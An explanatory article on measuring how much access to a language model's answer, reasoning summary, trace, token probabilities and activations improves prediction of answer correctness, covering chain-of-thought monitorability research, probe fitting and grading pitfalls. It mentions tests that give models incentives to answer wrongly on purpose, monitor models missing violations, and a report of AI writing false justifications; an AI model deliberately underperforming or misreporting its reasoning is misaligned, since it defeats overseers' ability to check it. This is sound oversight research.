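# How much access to a language model's outputs and internals helps predict whether its answers are correct

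## What the measurement asks and the terms it needs

Many current language models write out their working at length before answering a question. The company that runs the model can read all of it, but an outsider, such as a customer or an auditor, often gets only the answer, or the answer with a shortened version of the working. To measure how much the outsider loses, an evaluator can collect questions that a model has already answered, some correctly and some incorrectly, and try to identify the correct answers, first with little of the material and then with more. If the evaluator's success rate rises after seeing the working, the working held information about correctness that the evaluator could not get from the answer alone.

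### One run at five levels of access

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The usual method divides the larger number by the smaller and then keeps dividing by the remainder. Here, 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 = 7 × 21, so the answer is 21. Suppose a model writes a remainder of 11 instead of 21 at the second division, makes no other mistakes, and answers 1.

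A *run* is one complete attempt by the model to answer a question. It includes the prompt, the reasoning, the final answer and the numbers the model computed along the way. The *evaluator* is the person or organization that inspects runs from outside the model. An *access level* is the part of a run that the evaluator may inspect.

At the lowest level of access, the evaluator sees only the question and the answer, 1. They can discover that the answer is wrong by doing the arithmetic, but nothing in the answer itself indicates a mistake.

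The next level up is the *reasoning summary*, a shorter text, often written by another model, that a company shows in place of the full reasoning. It might include the faulty division, but it might equally read "applied the Euclidean algorithm and obtained 1", in which case the evaluator gains almost nothing.

The *reasoning trace* is the full text that the model writes before its final answer. Most of the literature calls it the "chain of thought", which Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes as step-by-step reasoning that a model generates before it answers. A reader with access to the trace can see the line with the remainder of 11, along with any backtracking or second attempt.

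The next level of access is to token probabilities. A model produces text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it gave the token 11 a probability of 0.48 and the token 21 0.45. The written trace would look just as confident as if the split had been 0.99 to 0.01, and only an evaluator with the probabilities could tell the two cases apart.

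The top level adds the *activations*, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. A vector can have thousands of entries and can't be interpreted by eye, so the evaluator needs a statistical method to extract information from it.

These levels are cumulative, so an evaluator who has the trace also has the answer. Algaba and colleagues call this kind of arrangement an "observability ladder" in the title of a 2026 study of reasoning summaries.

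### Readers and their scores

An evaluator needs a method, called a *reader*, to turn the material they may inspect into a score, for instance a number that should be high for correct runs and low for wrong ones. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* compares three kinds of reader: classifiers that work on activations, a classifier that works on word frequencies, and language models prompted to give a verdict. Its tasks concern other questions, such as whether a model copied a hint, so its results don't show how well these readers predict correctness, but the same readers could be used for that.

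The simplest reader is a *linear predictor*. It takes a list of features *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

The features might be the length of the trace, the average token probability, or how often the word "wait" occurs. The evaluator fits the weights on runs whose outcome is known, then applies them to runs not used for fitting. When the features are activations, the predictor is called a *linear probe*. A common version uses the activations from one layer at the last token.

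A language model would often predict correctness better than a linear predictor, but its score would reflect its own problem-solving ability as well as the contents of the run. For example, given the question about 1071 and 462 and the bare answer 1, a capable model can work out that the correct answer is 21 and reject the 1. A weighted sum of word counts cannot do this arithmetic, so its predictions have to rely on regularities in the material. However, a linear predictor misses anything that no weighted sum of its features captures, so a poor score is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

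The usual scale for comparing predictors is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random correct run gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Suppose three correct runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong runs score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct run with a wrong one. The correct run scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

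### Monitorability belongs to a model and a monitor together

Research on AI oversight has a broader term for what such scores express. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. The agent is the model under inspection, and the monitor is the reader together with whatever it may see. The property can be misconduct, reliance on a hint, or a wrong answer. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, lists actions, final outputs, chains of thought and activations among the material a monitor may see.

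Under this definition, monitorability depends on how informative the model's output is and how well the monitor can use it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons openly and honestly in French to a monitor that knows no French. The output contains everything the monitor needs, but the model is still unmonitorable for that monitor. The definition also doesn't require the trace to be a faithful record of the computation inside the model. A trace that leaves out most of that computation can still be good enough to predict the property in question.

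*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the word differently, treating monitorability as intrinsic to the evaluated model and independent of what a particular monitor can do. Yet its scores also come from a monitor's verdicts, with the same metric that Guan and colleagues use. Evidence that very different monitors rank models in the same order would support the intrinsic reading. Without it, it is safer to report each score with the model that produced the runs, the reader, and the access level.

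The metric is *g-mean squared*, the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags a run that has the property, and the true negative rate is how often it passes a run that doesn't. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 wrong runs and passes 90 of 100 correct ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags at random at any other rate scores less.

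Guan and colleagues chose this product, g-mean squared, because models differ in how often they show the behaviour under study, and more familiar metrics change with that frequency. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a monitor that approves every answer has an accuracy of 90% but detects no errors, and its g-mean squared is 0. The F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, also changes with frequency. If a monitor's true positive and true negative rates are both 0.99, its F1 is 0.99 when half of the runs show the behaviour. When only one run in a hundred shows it, half of the flags are false alarms and F1 falls to about 0.66, although the two rates are unchanged. G-mean squared is about 0.98 in both cases.

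Like g-mean squared, AUROC does not depend on the balance of right and wrong answers. G-mean squared requires a cut-off to produce yes-or-no verdicts, while AUROC uses the whole ranking. Their values are not directly comparable, because guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC and at most 0.25 on g-mean squared.

A further difference is what the monitor sees. Guan and colleagues gave monitors the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything together. The first two do not overlap, so neither is a higher level of access than the other. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and answer, which measures how informative the chain of thought is by itself. Measuring how much it adds for a monitor that already has the answer requires comparing monitors that saw everything with those that saw only the actions and answer.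 *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which runs six of these evaluations on 12 models, cannot measure this addition either, because it never shows the monitor the final answer.

### Why correctness is a convenient target

Guan and colleagues had no ready-made labels for some properties, such as whether a hint influenced an answer. For these cases they ran the model with and without the hint, checked whether its behaviour shifted, and tested whether the monitor could detect the influence. In both conditions they told the monitor that the hint was present, which was deliberately false in one, so that the wording of the instructions could not reveal the difference. If any model in a comparison showed the behaviour too rarely to support a confident estimate, they dropped the evaluation for every model in that comparison. Other evaluations try to provoke the behaviour, as in *The First Few Tokens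 Matter*, where one test gives models an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

Measuring correctness avoids most of these problems. An evaluator asks the model questions with known answers and compares its answers with the key. If the questions are hard enough, the model will get some wrong without being tempted to. Wrong answers are also frequent, which helps because the evaluator needs some runs to fit a predictor and others to test it.

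The labels are good but not perfect. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of 237 model-written solutions to physics problems, two sets of annotators agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases. The answer key was less reliable. The researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. An evaluator who grades mechanically against such a key will mark some correct runs as wrong, and we can't expect a predictor to reproduce the key's mistakes. Correctness is also a narrow property, because a right answer can rest on faulty reasoning.

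### Why the runs stay fixed

Comparing access levels by running the model afresh for each one would give results that are hard to interpret, because a model's behavior depends on its settings. For example, Anthropic's interface has an "effort" parameter that changes how often and how deeply Claude reasons, and Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Comparisons between models have the same problem. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, which generates text by diffusion, is about as monitorable as Gemma, a conventional model, although it writes less reasoning on every evaluation, so similar overall results may come from quite different runs.

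If the evaluator instead completes all the runs first and then changes only what the reader may inspect, the model's behaviour is the same at every level of access. Differences in scores can then come from the added material, how the reader uses it, or chance, but not from the model reasoning more at one level than at another. Summaries of the reasoning suit this design because, according to Anthropic, a separate model writes them and the reasoning model never receives them, so showing them doesn't change the run.

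*The Answer Is Not the Argument* shows how much can be learned from a fixed run, though its monitors were looking for errors in the reasoning, not predicting correctness. The researchers gave seven language-model monitors 82 flawed solutions with wrong final answers, along with a reference answer described as known to be correct. The reference was the true answer in one condition and the solution's own wrong answer in the other. The monitors flagged the solutions less often in the second condition, by 66 percentage points on average. Because the solutions were identical in both conditions, the difference had to come from the reference answer, provided the monitors had not changed. The researchers caution that they reached several monitors through hosted services and made the calls in several stages, so a provider could have updated a monitor between conditions without announcing it. Any comparison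 of this kind has to keep the monitor fixed as well as the runs.

The design also has a cost. Completed runs cannot show how a model would behave if it had learned that someone reads its reasoning.

### Who can see what at present

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and anyone with the computing resources to run it can record the trace, the probabilities and the activations. For closed models, access depends on what the provider sends back.

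Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, surveyed 55 reasoning models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. They sorted the models by whether a request returned the raw trace, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing. By their count, 35 returned the raw trace, including all the open-weight families and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models and xAI's Grok returned a summary and an encrypted block.

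The entry for Claude conflicts with Anthropic's current documentation, under which no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A developer can request a summary or receive a reasoning block with an empty text field, which is the default on most recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In both cases the block also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer can pass back to the server but cannot read. Some newer models may also refuse prompts that try to get them to reveal the reasoning in the answer. The conflict probably arose because the survey classified models by the field in which reasoning arrives, and Claude's summaries arrive, with a signature attached, in the field where other models put their raw traces. If so, 35 is too high by the number of Claude models in the sample. This may not apply to older models, since in December 2025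 OpenAI listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the outside models that gave access to the full chain of thought.

Even where a provider offers summaries of a model's reasoning, an evaluator cannot count on getting one. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompt settings, and the summary came back empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases. The models used between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens on reasoning that the researchers paid for but could not see. A customer billed for hidden tokens can still learn roughly how long the reasoning was.

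Outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities sometimes negotiate more. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for them but does not define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, each of which they match to a standard named in the Code:

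- AL1, which they match to "best practice", lets the evaluator query the model and read its raw chain of thought. It also covers versions without safety training and the option to switch safety filters off.
- AL2, for "the state of the art", adds the log-probabilities of output tokens, control over how the model samples its text, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data.
- AL3, for "more innovative" processes, adds full access to activations and to gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a model.

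Each level also includes information about the model and a minimum period for the work, which is 20 business days for AL1 and AL2 and longer for AL3. The matching is the researchers' own interpretation, and they accept that the Code allows others. The table compares their proposal with what people can obtain without special arrangements.

| Part of the run | Open-weight model on one's own hardware | Closed model through its public interface | Lowest proposed EU level |
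|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | AL1 |
| Reasoning summary | One can write it from the trace | From some providers, at times empty | AL1, by way of the full trace |
| Full reasoning trace | Yes | Not from OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic's current models | AL1 |
| Token probabilities | Yes | OpenAI has provided them in the past | AL2 |
| Activations | Yes | No | AL3 |

So the lowest proposed level already gives more access than paying customers of the largest closed providers get. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would lead evaluators to miss fewer dangerous capabilities. They weigh this against the risk of leaks, since log-probabilities alone can help an outsider reconstruct details of a model's architecture. They think that controlled interfaces and legal agreements can contain most of the risk, and that companies can feasibly provide AL2 today. They based their levels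 on existing literature, discussions with experts and the wording of the Code. The proposal doesn't estimate how much each further level improves prediction. Comparing readers on the same runs would provide that estimate, at least for a property as simple as correctness.

Such an estimate is hard to obtain for activations on the most widely used systems. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access, which includes activations, on a closed model. Researchers outside the companies have to study the top level of access on open-weight models.

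## Fixing the runs, grading them and setting the access levels

To measure how much predictive accuracy is lost at a lower level of access, a researcher also needs the higher levels and has to compare them all on the same runs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) makes this point about audits in general. In its framework, a researcher with full access runs the comparison in a controlled setting, and the results inform how much access real auditors should get. To study a language model's answers, the researcher picks questions, samples several runs on each, stores what the model produced, grades the answers and divides the questions into training and test sets. They fit the first predictor only after all of this is final.

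### Choosing questions and sampling runs

The model has to get a fair number of the questions wrong. If it answers 99% correctly, 4,000 runs contain about 40 errors, and a test set with a fifth of the runs has about eight. With only eight wrong runs, the AUROC estimate is very uncertain. The physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* have a better mix, with 83 of 237 wrong (35%).

The researchers narrowed the 228 physics questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* to 79. They kept the 178 without images, and then the 144 that require an exact answer, to make lucky guesses rarer. They then removed questions that only tested recall, set nine aside for a pilot and dropped another 11 during labelling. Some of the 11 had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumed 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, so a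 model that chose 10⁶ would have been marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

Guessing is a larger problem on multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate science questions, offers four options, so a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. A lucky guess gets the same label as a sound solution, which limits how well any predictor can do.

Several runs per question are better than one, because they show which questions the model gets right only sometimes. The evaluator has to sample with some randomness, or the runs will be nearly identical. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, a study of how models answer when they have to stop early, generated eight runs on each of 500 questions in one experiment, or 4,000 runs for each version of the prompt. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that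 *n* runs include at least one right and one wrong answer is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each run independently has a probability *p* = 0.9 of being correct, the chance that a question gets both correct and incorrect answers is 18% with two runs and 57% with eight. Only questions with both outcomes allow a within-question comparison, which ranks runs on the same question so that differences in difficulty between questions cannot improve a predictor's score.

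Mixed outcomes also limit how accurately anyone can predict correctness from the question alone. If a model gets a question right in 60% of its runs, a prediction that is the same for every run will be right at most 60% of the time. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes the same limit for a related task, predicting which answer a model will give.

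An evaluator who wants only questions that the model sometimes gets wrong can choose them using pilot runs, then discard those runs and sample new ones. Keeping the pilot runs would inflate the error rate. For example, suppose a model fails 5% of the time on every question. If the evaluator samples eight runs per question and keeps only the questions with at least one error, the model would appear to fail at least 12.5% of the time on those questions.

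### Storing each run

The evaluator should save the prompt, trace, answer and token probabilities during generation, storing the text as token numbers as well as characters. A model's tokenizer can sometimes split the same characters in more than one way, so text saved only as characters and fed back later may reach the model as a different sequence, with different probabilities and activations. Carlon and colleagues rebuilt their runs directly from stored token numbers. When they replayed finished reasoning, the option the model then favoured matched the run's own answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and test.

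Activations take up a lot of space. A 4,000-token run on a model with 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers produces about 820 million activation values. That is 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per value, and 4,000 such runs would fill 6.5 terabytes. To save space, evaluators can store activations from just a few layers, or recompute the activations later by passing the stored tokens through the same model.

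Recomputing activations works if the input is exactly the same. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer, rather than whether the answer was correct. Their monitors were small trainable additions to the model, not linear predictors, and did almost equally well on the original computation and on an exact replay. They then trained new monitors on changed inputs. For the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, AUROC was 0.96 with the original input, 0.95 with an extra system prompt and 0.88 with a paraphrase of the question. So a small difference in formatting matters little, but an evaluator who reconstructs the prompt from memory could lose some of the signal and wrongly conclude that activations are uninformative.

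### Grading the answers

The grading method that takes the least work is exact matching, where a program compares the final answer with the key. The program needs rules for equivalent answers, or it would reject "1/2" when the key has 0.5. The physics researchers accepted algebraically equivalent forms but not answers that matched only after excessive rounding, so 0.18 did not automatically match a key of 0.175. They also corrected the key for 14 of the 79 questions before showing it to any monitor.

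Open-ended answers need a judge, and a language model can be a poor one even when it has the reference answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade 59 analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jurors saw the code, the model's reasoning, its answer and the reference answer, and their votes determined whether the analysis was labelled correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury's label matched the human label in 42% of cases, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched in 53%.

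The jury was mostly too lenient. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It accepted one model's claim that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow, which was false because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. When the researchers required jurors to quote evidence from the code, the jury became too strict and labelled almost nothing correct. Two human annotators agreed with each other far more than the jury agreed with either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 between the humans and about 0.15 between the jury and each human.

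Checking whether a short answer matches a key is easier than judging a security analysis, so these figures are probably close to a worst case, but they are still a good reason to grade a sample by hand. A grader should see only the question, the final answer and the key. If it also reads the trace, persuasive reasoning there can influence the label and make the trace seem to predict correctness better than it does. One test in *The First Few Tokens Matter* keeps the label separate from the trace by having a separate grader label the final answer.

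Random errors in the labels lower every score. Suppose half the runs are correct and grading flips 5% of the labels at random. A predictor that ranks every truly correct run above every truly wrong one then gets an AUROC of 0.95 instead of 1. Systematic errors are worse, because a predictor can learn them. For example, if the grader rejects correct answers that come with units, a predictor that flags units will seem to detect mistakes.

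### Runs that never finish

Some runs reach the token limit before the model answers. In the study by Carlon and colleagues, 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on GPQA Diamond and 9.1% of those by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b were still going after 8,192 reasoning tokens.

Leaving out unfinished runs changes the sample, because models tend to reason longer on some questions than on others. Counting them as wrong raises the AUROC of a predictor that can detect missing answers, even if it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. For example, if 600 of 1,000 runs are correct, 200 are wrong and 200 are unfinished, a predictor that checks only whether there is an answer gets an AUROC of 0.75, because it ranks the unfinished runs below all the correct ones and guesses about the rest.

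Another option is to cut the reasoning off and force an answer, but this changes the run, so the answer is evidence about how the model performs under that token limit. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question, Qwen3-14B got 60.0% right when the researchers stopped it at 512 tokens and 76.6% when they stopped it at 8,192.

A generous token limit prevents most unfinished runs. For those that remain, the evaluator can report their number, compare access levels on the finished runs and then compute bounds. For reasoning that they could not replay, Carlon and colleagues computed bounds by counting all the missing outcomes as correct and then all as incorrect. If the ranking of access levels is the same in both cases, the missing runs don't affect the conclusion.

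### Splitting by question and freezing the data

All runs on a question have to go into the same set, either training or test. Suppose a model fails a question about violin acoustics in seven of eight runs. If six of the runs are in the training set and two are in the test set, a word-count predictor will give "violin" a negative weight and score well on the two test runs. That score would not carry over to new questions, because the predictor has memorized this one. Variants of a question, such as the same problem with different numbers, should stay together for the same reason.

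The same grouping applies when estimating the results' uncertainty. The physics researchers had three solutions to each question, which share a difficulty and an answer key, so the 237 solutions carry less information than 237 independent ones would. They drew 79 questions at random with replacement, kept all the solutions to each question they drew, recomputed the result, and repeated this 2,000 times. They used the middle 95% of the results as their confidence interval. Resampling individual solutions would have made the intervals too narrow.

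Most predictors also have settings, such as which layer to use, and the evaluator should choose these on a third set of questions, the validation set. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each probe and 99 possible cut-offs on validation data, then fixed the best ones before testing.

The evaluator should now freeze the runs, labels, summaries, split, definitions of the levels and planned comparisons. Labels are the easiest of these to get wrong. If the evaluator later rechecks only the runs where the predictor disagreed with the answer key, each correction to the key will raise the predictor's score, while errors that agree with the predictor will remain. The physics researchers fixed three comparisons before they queried any monitor with a swapped reference answer, and they disclosed that they had defined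 two further analyses after seeing the results.

### The levels and their features

| Level | Contents | Who usually has it | Possible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The answer, with or without the explanation around it | Every user | Length, format, word counts, text embedding |
| Reasoning summary | A short text based on the trace | Customers of some closed models | The same, and whether the summary is empty |
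| Reasoning trace | All text before the final answer | Users of open-weight models; the developer | Length, counts of words such as "wait", text embedding |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token the model wrote, and perhaps of the alternatives | Users of open-weight models; customers of some closed ones | Average or lowest log-probability; probability of the answer tokens |
| Activations | One vector per layer and token | Users who run an open-weight model themselves; the developer | One layer at the last token; an average over tokens |

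Even the lowest access level needs a precise definition, because the "answer" might be a single number or a page of explanation. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the visible output alone was 1,000 to 1,300 tokens long. An explanation of that length may contain much of what a summary would, so if the evaluator counts it as part of the answer, the summary will seem to add little. Li and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by treating the user-facing explanation as a separate level, below the summary.

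The simplest text features are word counts. A common version, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's count in a run by log(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of runs and *d* is the number of runs that contain the word. In a set of 4,000 runs, a word that appears in 50 of them gets a weight of log(80), or about 4.4, and a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of zero. The evaluator should compute *N* and *d* from training runs only.

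A text embedding is a vector that another model computes to represent the meaning of a text. It captures more than word counts do, but it also brings in some of what that other model has learned. If the embedding model can distinguish wrong answers from right ones, its embeddings help the predictor, even though the predictor is still a weighted sum.

Averaging token probabilities can hide an important uncertain choice. In the greatest common divisor example, the mistaken remainder of 11 had a probability of 0.48. The natural logarithm of 0.48 is −0.73, compared with −0.01 for 0.99, so over a trace of 200 tokens this choice changes the average log-probability by less than 0.004. The lowest log-probability in the trace would reveal it, but in a long trace that measure might also reflect an unimportant choice between two synonyms.

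The same problem arises with activations. Li and colleagues averaged them over the first 256 reasoning tokens in each layer to predict whether a trace contained certain steps of a security analysis. A correctness probe limited to that span would miss an error at token 900. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, warn that coarse averages may obscure how the signal varies between tokens and layers. Two studies use finer methods, though to predict something other than correctness. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* applies a probe at every token and finds that the whole series of scores separates future behaviours better than a single reading. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, predict whether a model relied on a hint, using a probe that learns how to weight the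 answer tokens and layers.

When an evaluator uses activations from a single token, the token's position matters because a model computes each token's activations from that token and everything before it. Activations at the last token of the question can reflect only the question, because the model hasn't started its reasoning. An evaluator who compares activations with the full trace should therefore take them from the last token of the answer, where they can reflect the whole run.

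### Whether the evaluator sees the question

An answer of 1 means little to an evaluator who doesn't know the question. If they then receive a trace that begins "1071 = 2 × 462 + 147", they learn both what the question was and how the model approached it, and their score may go up for either reason.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) has notation that makes the difference clear. *X* is the prompt, *Z* the trace, *O* the final answer and *Y* the property to predict, which the analysis assumes is a function of the answer and possibly the prompt. Correctness fits this assumption, because the question and the answer together settle whether the answer is right. It follows that

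*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*, *O*) = 0

The left side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about correctness for someone who already has the question and the answer. It is zero because a perfect reader could solve the problem and would have no uncertainty left. Real readers can't solve every problem, so a trace can still help them, and the increase in their score measures how much it helps. If the question is hidden, the relevant quantity is *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *O*), which can be large even for a perfect reader, partly because the trace reveals the question.

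*The Answer Is Not the Argument* summarizes the observability-ladder study by Algaba and colleagues, in which the value of adding summaries and traces changed substantially depending on whether the reader saw the prompt. An evaluator who wants to measure the value of the reasoning should therefore show the prompt at every level. Hiding it can be realistic, for instance if an auditor isn't allowed to read what users wrote.

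### Who writes the summary

Open-weight models come without official summaries, so the evaluator has to produce them, usually with a language model, and the result depends on that model and its instructions. In the run where the model wrote a remainder of 11 instead of 21 and answered 1, a capable summarizer might write 21 without comment. The summary would then contradict the answer, and a reader could detect the error from the summarizer's correction rather than from the trace. A summarizer might also remark that the second division looks wrong, which is a verdict on correctness that a word-count predictor would quickly learn to use. In both cases the summary could score higher than the trace it came from, which would be a sign that something had gone wrong in the summarizing.

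Li and colleagues point out that a summary may also leave out the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. They did not test this, since their experiments used only raw traces and activations. However, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found summaries from commercial systems that were far shorter than the reasoning, and some that gave the answer early, presented a check as an independent derivation, or turned a hedged recollection into a definite value.

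The wording of a summarizer's instructions can matter as much as the choice of summarizer. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), a study of how models differ in their reasoning, includes two example prompts. The first is an instruction for a Qwen3 model to condense a step of its own reasoning to the key information, so that a reader could reconstruct the step, which would be a reasonable starting point for an access level. The second is a request for changes to a summary that would improve the model's chance of answering correctly, by adding kinds of reasoning that are more common in correct runs and removing kinds that are more common in wrong ones. Those changes suit the study's purpose, but in an access comparison they would remove differences between correct and wrong runs that are useful for prediction.

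It is safest to give the summarizer the trace but not the answer key or the grade, and to tell it to report mistakes as they stand without commenting on them. Every summary should come from the same model and prompt. The evaluator can then check a sample of summaries for intermediate results that differ from the trace. It also helps to repeat the comparison with a second summarizer. If the value of the summary level changes a lot, the result reflects the choice of summarizer. Even a stable result may not apply to a company's own summaries, because the company may use different instructions.

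The study also needs a rule for empty summaries. If it aims to measure how much a particular company's customers can learn, it should keep the empty summaries, because customers receive them. If it dropped them, it would measure the value of a summary only for the runs that have one.

### Cumulative levels and levels tested alone

Goyal and colleagues started their predictor with the reply text, then added word probabilities and hidden layers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) instead has separate settings for the chain of thought alone, the model's action alone and all messages together, much like the evaluations by Guan and colleagues.

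How much an access level improves prediction depends on what the evaluator already has. Suppose the AUROC is 0.60 with the answer alone, 0.68 with the answer and summary, and 0.75 with the answer, summary and trace. The summary raises the AUROC by 0.08 for an evaluator who has only the answer, but adds nothing for one who already has the trace and can find the same information there.

A trace often states the final answer, so evaluators who test the trace alone may think they have withheld the answer when they haven't. Deleting the last paragraph, where the answer appears, doesn't solve the problem, since models often settle on an answer earlier. In experiments by Carlon and colleagues, Qwen3-14B got 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions right without any reasoning, 76.6% with its reasoning cut off at 8,192 tokens, and 76.8% with complete reasoning. The researchers deliberately kept answers that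 the model stated within its reasoning. This does no harm in a cumulative comparison, because the evaluator already has the answer before the trace is added.

The order of presentation should also stay the same across access levels, at least when the readers are people or language models. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve ten reasoning problems modeled on a law school admission test. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the full trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary next to the answer. People with summaries did about as well as people with only the answer. Any difference between the trace and summary groups could come from the text or from its position, which is acceptable in a study of interfaces but not in a comparison of access levels.

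More access doesn't guarantee a higher score. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a security simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card for the model gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. This test used a language model to detect violations, but a linear predictor can also get worse if the new level adds thousands of features and there are only a few hundred runs to fit them on. An evaluator should therefore report a drop as measured and not assume that the higher level must be at least as good.

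## Fitting a linear predictor at each level and comparing the scores

Once the runs, labels and splits are final, the evaluator fits one linear predictor per access level and uses each one to score the same test runs. The fitting takes a few lines of code with standard software, but it is harder to tell whether a difference between two scores comes from the added material or is an artifact of the fitting.

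### Logistic regression

The usual linear predictor for a yes-or-no outcome is *logistic regression*. It takes the weighted sum of features, *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, and converts it to a probability that the run is correct:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. To fit the weights, the software minimises

*J* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + (*α*/2) Σ *w*²

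The first sum is the *log loss* over the *N* training runs, with *y* = 1 for a correct run and 0 for a wrong one. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A correct run adds 0.11 if the predictor gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the predictor gave it 0.1. The second sum penalizes large weights. A larger *α* pulls all the weights towards zero, so the predictor relies less on any pattern that only a few training runs support.

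Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, fit linear probes with this formula. They copy the activations from one token of a model's reasoning into a second run, where the model has to answer at once, and predict whether the second run gives the right answer. They don't predict whether an ordinary run, with no copied activations, is correct, but the same fitting procedure can be used for that without changes.

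They also standardise every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data. The penalty applies equally to all weights, but trace length runs into the thousands and needs only a tiny weight, while average log-probability varies by a few tenths and needs a large one. Without standardising, the penalty would suppress average log-probability just because of its units.

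### Choosing the penalty and the layer

With a separate validation set, the evaluator fits the predictor at several values of *α*, keeps the one with the highest validation AUROC and only then uses the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas try eight values, from 0.0001 to 1,000. They use nested cross-validation instead of a single split, which makes better use of a small dataset. They divide the questions into five folds and set one aside. For each *α*, they train on three of the remaining folds and score the fourth, repeating this until each of the four has been scored. They pick the *α* with the best average, refit on all four folds and score the fold they set aside. They repeat the whole procedure with each of the five folds set aside in turn, so every question gets a score from a predictor that was not fitted on it. This requires 165 fits per layer, which takes little compute with logistic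 regression.

The evaluator should choose the layer in the same way. Suppose a model has 40 layers, each with a true AUROC of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.03 on the test set. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring layer would score about 0.76 by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real bias is smaller, but it still favours activations over levels of access that don't involve choosing a layer.

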